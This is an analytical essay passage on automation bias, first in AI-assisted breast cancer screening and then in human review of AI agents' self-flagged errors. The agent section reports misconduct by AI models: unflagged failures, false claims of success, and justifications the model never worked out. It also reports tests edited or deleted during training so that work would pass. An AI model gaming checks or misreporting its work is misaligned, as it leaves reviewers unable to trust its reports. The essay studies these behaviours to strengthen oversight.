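Radiologists may respond differently when the AI is the first of two readers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Strasbourg with 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers and saw the boxes that a first reader had drawn around suspicious areas. For each case, the researchers chose at random whether the first reader was an AI or one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader knew which. The boxes looked the same whether an AI or a radiologist had drawn them.

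The design produced 1,760 readings, with each breast counted separately. The table shows the results of the 368 readings of breasts with cancer.

| First reader | Second reader recalled | Second reader missed |
|---|---|---|
| Found the cancer | 303 | 13 |
| Missed the cancer | 20 | 32 |

The second readers missed 62% of the cancers that the first reader had missed and 4% of those the first reader had found. This difference does not show that missing boxes misled them, because some cancers are hard for any reader to detect and no second reader worked without boxes for comparison.

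The AI had boxed all 13 cancers in the top row, so the second readers dismissed 13 correct boxes from the AI and none from a human colleague. The AI had also drawn 304 false boxes, which may have made the readers sceptical. In Meyer's terms, they showed a lack of compliance, but they could still have had too much reliance on the AI.

The 32 cancers that both readers missed are more relevant to false-negative prompts. The paper does not divide them between AI and human first readers, but its sensitivity figures imply a roughly even split. The number of cancers the AI itself missed is less clear. One table lists eight, which would appear in about 16 readings with the AI first, but the AI's stated sensitivity of 83.6% implies about twice as many. The second readers overlooked nearly all of the AI's misses if the table is right, or about half if the stated sensitivity is right.

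When the second readers knew whether the first reader was an AI, they corrected more of its errors, 19.1% compared with 13.6%. The paper's counts imply a much higher rate in both conditions, so the size of the change is uncertain. Sossavi and colleagues took this as a sign that disclosure encourages scrutiny. But 193 of the 213 corrections in the whole study removed a false box, and only 20 found a missed cancer. Knowing that a box comes from an AI gives a reader a reason to question it, but may do little to help the reader find a cancer that has no box.

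Final sensitivity was 90.7% when a human read first and 85.2% when the AI did, although both had found similar shares of the cancers at the first reading. The 13 dismissed boxes are enough to explain the difference in final sensitivity.

### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, is the strongest evidence that AI can improve a screening programme. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in MASAI, screening detected 6.4 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.0 without, and that AI reduced reading work by 44.2%. In a Korean study, detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per thousand when single readers used AI. Detection also rose in large German and Danish studies.

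A higher detection rate does not prove that readers missed fewer harmful cancers, since some of the extra cancers they found might never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues therefore counted the interval cancers in each group in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). HealthDay reported the results in *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

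| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per thousand women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse than double reading, but did not show that it was better. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, whereas with the older CAD in Lehman's study, the gain was in in-situ cancers.

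The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, followed by about 82 and 93 interval cancers respectively. Sensitivity therefore rose mainly because screening found 76 more cancers, and only slightly because there were 11 fewer interval cancers.

### How a loss could be hidden in the total

As the formula for the HTA trial showed, a gain on the cancers that software marks can outweigh, and so hide, a loss on the others. MASAI used Transpara version 1.7, the older version in the Norwegian study. If the Norwegian percentages applied in Sweden, a rough calculation suggests that about 34 of the 262 cancers found by standard double reading in MASAI would have scored below 10. AI-supported screening could miss these cancers because the software would have given them a low score and sent them to one reader instead of two.

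In Nottingham, readers using AI failed to recall about 45% of the cancers the AI missed that they had recalled without it. The same rate in MASAI would mean losing about 15 of 34 such cancers, or 0.3 per thousand women. Since the AI group detected 76 more cancers overall than the group without AI, it would have gained about 91 elsewhere. Even if it had lost all 34, it would still have detected many more cancers, which is a strong argument for using the AI despite any such effect.

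Researchers could not detect a loss of 15 cancers from MASAI's count of interval cancers, because the confidence interval extends from about 33 fewer interval cancers with AI to about 17 more, and some of the lost cancers would not be found until a later screening round. The published totals are therefore compatible both with an effect as strong as the one in Nottingham and with no effect.

The trial's data could distinguish between these possibilities. Kristina Lång, one of MASAI's researchers, told AuntMinnie (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*) that the team plans to run the same AI on the control group's mammograms. Random assignment makes the low-scoring women in the two groups comparable, and no reader saw the scores in the control group. If readers do worse on cancers that the AI misses, screening should have found fewer cancers among low-scoring women in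 the AI group than in the control group, and more interval cancers should have followed.

If the loss were as large as Nottingham's, about 34 cancers would be found in the control group and 19 in the AI group, a difference only just larger than chance would usually produce. Lång said the team would test whether AI reduces false positives among low-risk cases and false negatives among high-risk ones. The same comparison could also reveal an increase in false negatives among low-risk cases, which is the effect at issue here.

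That comparison would still combine the effect of the score on the reader with the effect of losing the second reader. If the programme kept each radiologist's own decision, the researchers could compare the single reader in the AI group with the first reader alone in the control group. Any remaining difference on low-scoring cancers would be due to working with the AI. Lång's team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect. This would exclude those that no reader could have found.

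### A system that reports its own uncertainty

One response to misplaced reassurance is software that indicates when its output is unreliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes one such system, which Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School and her colleagues presented at RSNA's meeting in December 2026. It sorts cases into three zones. Positive predictions are reliable in the rule-in zone, and negative predictions are reliable in the rule-out zone. For cases in the uncertain zone, radiologists are advised to rely on their own assessment.

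Hall reports a mean sensitivity of 95% with this system (93% in the article's summary), compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% for unassisted reading. Specificity and the overall area under the curve did not differ significantly. Bahl said that larger reader studies and tests in varied screening populations were still needed.

The cases were very different from those in ordinary screening. In unassisted reading, only 66.4% of the cases judged negative were free of cancer (the negative predictive value), compared with 99.9% for radiologists in the American study of risk thresholds. A gain of 33 percentage points in sensitivity on such a set is promising, but it does not predict the gain in a clinic.

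Total sensitivity also does not show the errors that matter most for over-reliance, which are cancers that the system wrongly places in the rule-out zone. Readers see advice to look carefully at cases in the uncertain zone, but for these cancers they see a statement that the system's negative result is reliable. The Warwick experiments suggest that such a statement reassures people more than a blank image does. A fair test would report how many cancers fall into the rule-out zone and how often readers recall them with and without the label.

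## Reviewers who rely on an AI agent to flag its own doubts

Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files over many steps) to forecast next year's sales. The agent collects the records, writes code to clean them, fits a model and produces a report. It flags that some customers appear twice in the records and that the figures for one region look too low. The manager who must approve the forecast has half an hour, so she checks those two problems. She does not read the code that treated every missing price as zero, because the agent did not flag it.

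The agent's flags correspond to CAD's prompts, and the missing prices correspond to a cancer that CAD left unmarked. If the manager would have found the mistake in a report without flags, the flags led her into an omission error. Otherwise, they did no harm.

The argument from mammography to this kind of review has three premises:

1. Agents leave some of their errors unflagged.
2. Reviewers check unflagged work less carefully than they would if there were no flags at all.
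3. The errors that reviewers miss as a result can outnumber the extra errors that flags help them find.

There is strong evidence that agents leave errors unflagged, but much less about how flags affect the people who review the work.

### Errors that agents do not flag

An agent may fail to flag an error because its reasoning contains no sign of a problem, or because it expressed a doubt in its reasoning but left it out of its report.

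*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents judge finished work. Coding agents attempted 100 software tasks, which on average required changes to about four files. A second agent running the same model then read each patch (the set of changes) and estimated the probability that it was correct. This agent could read the files but not run the tests.

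| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate | Discrimination, standard review | Discrimination, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Discrimination is the chance that a random working patch received a higher estimate than a random failing one. Guessing would score 0.5, and with only 100 tasks, none of the standard reviews clearly did better.

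A reviewer could treat these estimates as flags and check only patches that scored below 70%. Under the standard instructions, that reviewer would skip 72% of the failing patches. However, the agents rated whole patches, and flags on particular lines might work better. The tasks were also hard for these models, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones.

Agents seem especially poor at noticing mistakes that produce no error message. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a coding agent that worked on tasks in business software and almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. Malformed code caused an error that the agent could correct, but breaking a business policy usually caused none. In one task, the agent invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in a fridge and wrote working code to follow it. The researchers found the mistakes only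 by checking the outcome separately.

Reviewers of AI data analysis face the same problem. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read other agents' analyses and estimated how often repeating each one with slightly different but reasonable choices would give a more positive answer. Where the data contained a real effect, the estimates correlated only moderately (0.34) with the results of actual repeats. Most estimates were between 30 and 70 out of 100. The agent was unsure so often that its doubts would give a reviewer little help in deciding where to look.

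The other kind of failure, in which a doubt never reaches the reader, has a longer history. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to express their uncertainty, which could lead people to rely on wrong answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published assessment of Claude Opus 5, shows that the problem persists. Anthropic used automated summaries to review about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training. The clearest worrying pattern was confident answers that the model's own reasoning did not support. On one visual puzzle, the model guessed option B in its reasoning, but its reply justified B with a geometrical analysis it had never carried out.

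Anthropic called the number of such cases surprising but gave no rate. People who tried the model before release also complained that it made confident claims and later withdrew them. Monitoring of internal use found that fewer than 0.01% of responses contained seriously misleading accounts of how the model had reached an answer. That figure does not cover errors that left no sign in the model's reasoning.

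Some measures are improving. In Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 5 disclosed its own bad or lazy work substantially more often than earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a later model, reports fewer false claims to have finished a task. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a business blog's second-hand account of an earlier card, says that the share of dishonest code summaries fell from 65.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% with Fable 5. On factual questions without reference material, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

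Opus 5 also found the flaw every time Anthropic planted one in a dataset or in the code that processed it. But these were other people's mistakes, so the test is weak evidence of how often the model would flag its own.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own misbehaviour. After answering, the model was asked to write a "confession" that listed the instructions the answer should have followed, assessed whether it had followed each one, and noted any uncertainties. During training, the confession was rewarded only for honesty, and admitting a violation did not reduce the reward for the answer.

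In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calls these false negatives, but 4.4% is a share of all cases, not of violations. The share of violations left unconfessed would be 22% if the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, and about 7% if it had broken them in 60%.

Almost all the failures to confess occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Confession training therefore seems mainly to make a model report doubts it would otherwise leave out. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

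### How flags affect the checking of unflagged work

Most experiments on how people respond to a model's uncertainty use short answers rather than long tasks. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises controlled studies showing that how a model expresses uncertainty can change how much people rely on it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) adds that only some ways of showing uncertainty help people rely on the right answers.

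A flag may also affect more than the passage it covers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested several ways of improving reliance. Only the group that saw highlights on uncertain text rated the model lower than the control group did on every measure of perception. The researchers thought the highlights might have made people too doubtful. If flags lower trust in the whole answer, people might check the unflagged parts more, which is the opposite of what happened with CAD. But people who rate a model lower may not check its work more.

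In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with a language model's answer, and recorded what the participants checked. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty scores. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

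Scores for each step are the most similar of these to an agent's flags, and they reduced checking. Participants who saw the scores followed links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who didn't, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggested that participants were using the scores to judge the answer instead of checking other sources.

These results support the premise that people check less when a model reports its doubts, but the searches participants skipped were mostly on correct answers. Participants who saw scores for each step searched on 15.7% of the questions the model got right and 33.9% of those it got wrong. The second figure is almost the same as the average for the group without scores. Participants accepted about as many wrong answers with step scores (51.9%) as without scores (51.7%). With 48 people in each group,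 the study could have missed a change of up to about ten percentage points.

Shading individual words raised people's agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose for both correct and wrong answers, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. Perhaps the unshaded words reassured people, but the study did not test this.

An experiment on code comes closer to measuring what people do with unflagged parts. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers at a technology company each corrected AI-written code for three short tasks. One task had no highlights. In another, the highlights marked tokens (words or symbols) that the AI had given a low probability when it wrote them. In the third, they marked tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had edited.

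| Result | No highlights | AI's low-probability tokens | Tokens others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | None highlighted | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Average share of tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Average time (10-minute limit) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |

Programmers left significantly more of the unhighlighted code unchanged when the highlights showed what others had edited (87.1%) than when there were no highlights (79.3%). Only the 79.3% figure includes the tokens most in need of correction, so the resemblance to the effect in mammography may come from comparing different code.

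The published averages imply that these highlights covered about 23% of the tokens. If programmers without highlights left 53% of those tokens unchanged, they left 87.1% of the other tokens unchanged, the same share as programmers with highlights, so the highlights had no effect there. If they left only a third of those tokens unchanged, as the earlier programmers' edits would suggest, they left about 93% of the other tokens unchanged, and the highlights would have made people edit the other tokens slightly more.

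One task did contain an error outside the highlights. The only highlight based on earlier edits marked a stray zero, and deleting the zero was enough to pass every test the programmers could run. The code still failed in one unusual case that the tests did not cover. The accuracy scores counted only those tests, so they could not show whether a programmer had noticed the remaining error.

None of these studies compares, as a main result, how often people found the same unflagged errors with and without flags elsewhere in the work. The 2004 experiment and the Nottingham study made the equivalent comparison for mammograms and found large drops in detection. For agents, a direct test would give reviewers the same long piece of work with known errors, show the agent's flags to a random half of the reviewers, and compare how many of the unflagged errors each half found.

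### How reassuring a missing flag should be

Like readers using CAD, reviewers have some reason to relax when a step has no flag. Suppose an agent's work has 200 steps, 20 of which contain an error, and the agent flags half of the errors and 5% of the sound steps.

| Steps | With an error | Sound | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 171 | 5.5% |
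| All | 20 | 180 | 10% |

The odds of an error in an unflagged step are the original odds multiplied by 0.5/0.95, or 0.53. Unflagged steps are therefore about half as risky as the average step, and a reviewer who treats them as cleared will approve ten errors.

The flags are still very useful when time is short. Suppose a reviewer can check 40 of the 200 steps and recognises any error in a step she checks. She would find four errors on average if she chose the steps at random, and about 11 if she started with the 19 flagged steps and chose the other 21 at random.

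The multiplier of 0.53 is an average over all errors. If the agent flags 80% of its simple slips but only 10% of its misunderstandings of the task, a missing flag cuts the odds of a slip to about a fifth of what they were (0.2/0.95) but barely changes the odds of a misunderstanding (0.9/0.95). Low AI scores were similarly weak evidence against the cancers that readers found difficult.

### When flags do more harm than good

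The formula for the HTA trial can also show when flags would lead reviewers to find fewer errors overall. The net change is the gain on flagged errors minus the loss on unflagged ones, each weighted by that group's share of all errors. All the rates in the next table are invented.

| Case | Errors flagged | Reviewer finds, flagged errors | Reviewer finds, unflagged errors | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
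| Careful reviewer who relaxes a little | 50% | 60% without flags, 90% with | 60% without flags, 45% with | +7.5 points |
| Careful reviewer who relaxes a lot | 50% | 60% without flags, 90% with | 60% without flags, 20% with | −5 points |
| Agent that flags fewer errors | 20% | 60% without flags, 90% with | 60% without flags, 45% with | −6 points |
| Hurried reviewer | 50% | 20% without flags, 90% with | 20% without flags, 0% with | +25 points |

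With a proportional loss as large as Nottingham's (about 45%), a careful reviewer would catch 33% of unflagged errors instead of 60%. If the agent flagged half of its errors, the net gain would then be only 1.5 percentage points.

The hurried reviewer finds more errors overall with flags, even though she stops looking at unflagged work, because she was finding so few errors there before. Flags are therefore most likely to cause a net loss when they replace a thorough review. A company might let that happen gradually by giving reviewers less time once the flags seem to be working. The totals also count all errors equally, but a review that finds more small errors and misses a serious one could be worse.

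### How agent review differs from reading mammograms

Unlike CAD, which inspects an image it did not make, an agent reports on its own work. If it misunderstands what the client wanted, the same misunderstanding can cause an error and keep the agent from flagging it. In one of Kaddour's tasks, an agent that had seen only the problem estimated a 45% chance of success and named a setting that would be hard to get right. Another agent, shown a plausible-looking patch, estimated 82%, and the patch failed. Across all three models, estimates made before any attempt were slightly better than standard reviews at distinguishing success from failure, although the differences could be due to chance.

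This difference makes flags less reliable than an independent check of similar quality. But the usefulness of the review depends on whether the reviewer misses the same errors as the agent. A manager who knows her business might immediately see that nobody stores circuit boards in a fridge, but she is less likely to catch a subtle mistake in a statistical method that the agent also missed.

Unlike CAD, an agent also has a record of its own work, which can show which steps it guessed, skipped or failed to test. If it reported all of these, its flags could be better than an outsider's. The puzzle in the Opus 5 card is an example of an error the agent could have flagged, because the guess was plain in its reasoning but missing from its answer.

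Mammogram readers learned to dismiss CAD's frequent false marks. An agent that flags only a few steps would waste less of the reviewer's time, so reviewers would probably take each flag more seriously and gain more from it. But an agent that flags little also tends to miss more of its errors. If it flagged only 10% of errors and 1% of correct steps, the absence of a flag would lower the odds of an error by only about 9%. It is unclear whether reviewers would realise how little this should reassure them.

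Errors in agents' work are much more common than cancers in screening, at least on hard tasks. Reviewers who often find mistakes in unflagged work would have good reason to keep looking for them, whereas readers rarely see CAD miss a cancer. This advantage will shrink as agents improve, and it doesn't apply to errors that are discovered only months later.

CAD gives no message about areas it leaves unmarked, but the unflagged parts of an agent's report usually contain definite claims, such as that the data are complete or that the code works. The Warwick experiments suggest that an explicit negative message reassures people more than no message does. Agent review could therefore be more dangerous than reading with CAD in this respect.

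Agents can also explain their work, whereas CAD marks came without explanations. An explanation attached to a flag can help the reviewer decide whether the doubt matters, but explanations can also make unflagged errors more convincing. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites experiments showing that explanations can increase people's reliance on AI without improving the decisions people and AI make together, and that citations can increase trust even when the sources give weak support.

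The reviewer's biggest advantage over a radiologist is that she can often test the work. A radiologist who doubts a shadow has to recall the woman to learn more, while someone reviewing code can run it within seconds. A test can reveal an error that neither the agent nor the reviewer suspected, but it can also give false reassurance, as it could have for the programmers who deleted the stray zero. Tests that the agent cannot change are more trustworthy, because Anthropic saw Opus 5 occasionally edit or delete tests during training so that its work would pass.

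### Remedies

The work on confessions suggests that training can make flags more complete. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to stop models from making statements that they internally represent as false. Prompts that encourage honesty and further training on examples that discourage deception worked best. Such methods should help with doubts that a model leaves out, but not with mistakes that it does not detect.

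Better flags also make it more reasonable for reviewers to check unflagged steps less carefully. In the example of 200 steps, an agent that flagged 90% of its errors would leave two errors among 173 unflagged steps. Reviewers would have little reason to check those steps, and would probably miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

A separate checker can look for mistakes the first agent missed. When Kaddour's team told the reviewing agents to search for bugs before estimating the chance of success, the share of failing patches given at least a 70% chance fell from 72% to 45%. The average cost rose from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch. In one case, the standard reviewer gave a failing one-line patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer found that a later part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

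Some of the improvement came only from a stricter standard. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the new instructions lowered estimates for working and failing patches by almost the same amount (11 and 12 points), so the agent had become stricter overall. With the other two models, estimates fell further for failing patches than for working ones (18 points compared with 5 for Gemini, and 16 compared with 8 for Claude), but neither difference was statistically significant.

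A different model may not be an independent checker. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, so an outside checker would avoid some favouritism. But Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and every combination of models was overconfident. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those predictions were correct. When models make the same mistakes, a second model's approval may strongly reassure a reviewer but adds little evidence that a patch is correct.

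Reviewing the work before seeing the agent's flags would let reviewers form their own impression first, but in mammography this did not reliably keep readers from missing cancers that the software left unmarked. A full unaided review also takes the time that flags are supposed to save. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that making people think before they accept AI advice may reduce over-reliance but takes more effort. A quicker option would be for reviewers to write down the parts they most want to check, and then open the agent's list.

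Random checks of unflagged steps would give reviewers direct evidence of what the flags miss. If a reviewer checked 20 of the 181 unflagged steps in the example, she would find 1.1 errors on average, but would have a 30% chance of finding none. One check of this size is therefore weak evidence about a single report. An organisation that combined the results of many reviews could estimate how often unflagged steps contain errors, and for which kinds of work. Choosing the steps at random also prevents reviewers from checking only the parts that are quick to read.

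Random checks do not show which errors reviewers overlook, but an organisation could find out by inserting known errors into unflagged parts of the work and counting how many its reviewers find. The City University team proposed a similar test for CAD. The planted errors would have to resemble the agent's real ones, since obvious slips would make reviewers look more careful than they are. The organisation could reuse mistakes found in earlier checks. Someone would also have to remove every planted error before anyone used the work.

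Developers could publish the share of errors that their agents leave unflagged and the share of sound steps that they flag. Reviewers would need both figures to judge what they can infer from a missing flag. OpenAI's 4.4% is not enough for this without the rate of violations. The figures would also need to be broken down by type of task and error, because a good average can hide a poor record on misunderstandings.

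Figures on an agent's miss rate would probably be more useful to the people who decide how much unflagged work to check than to individual reviewers. In the Warwick experiments, even a strong warning that CAD's marks were often wrong did not clearly help people find unmarked cancers. An organisation that knows the miss rate can require a set number of checks on unflagged work, whether or not the reviewer feels reassured.
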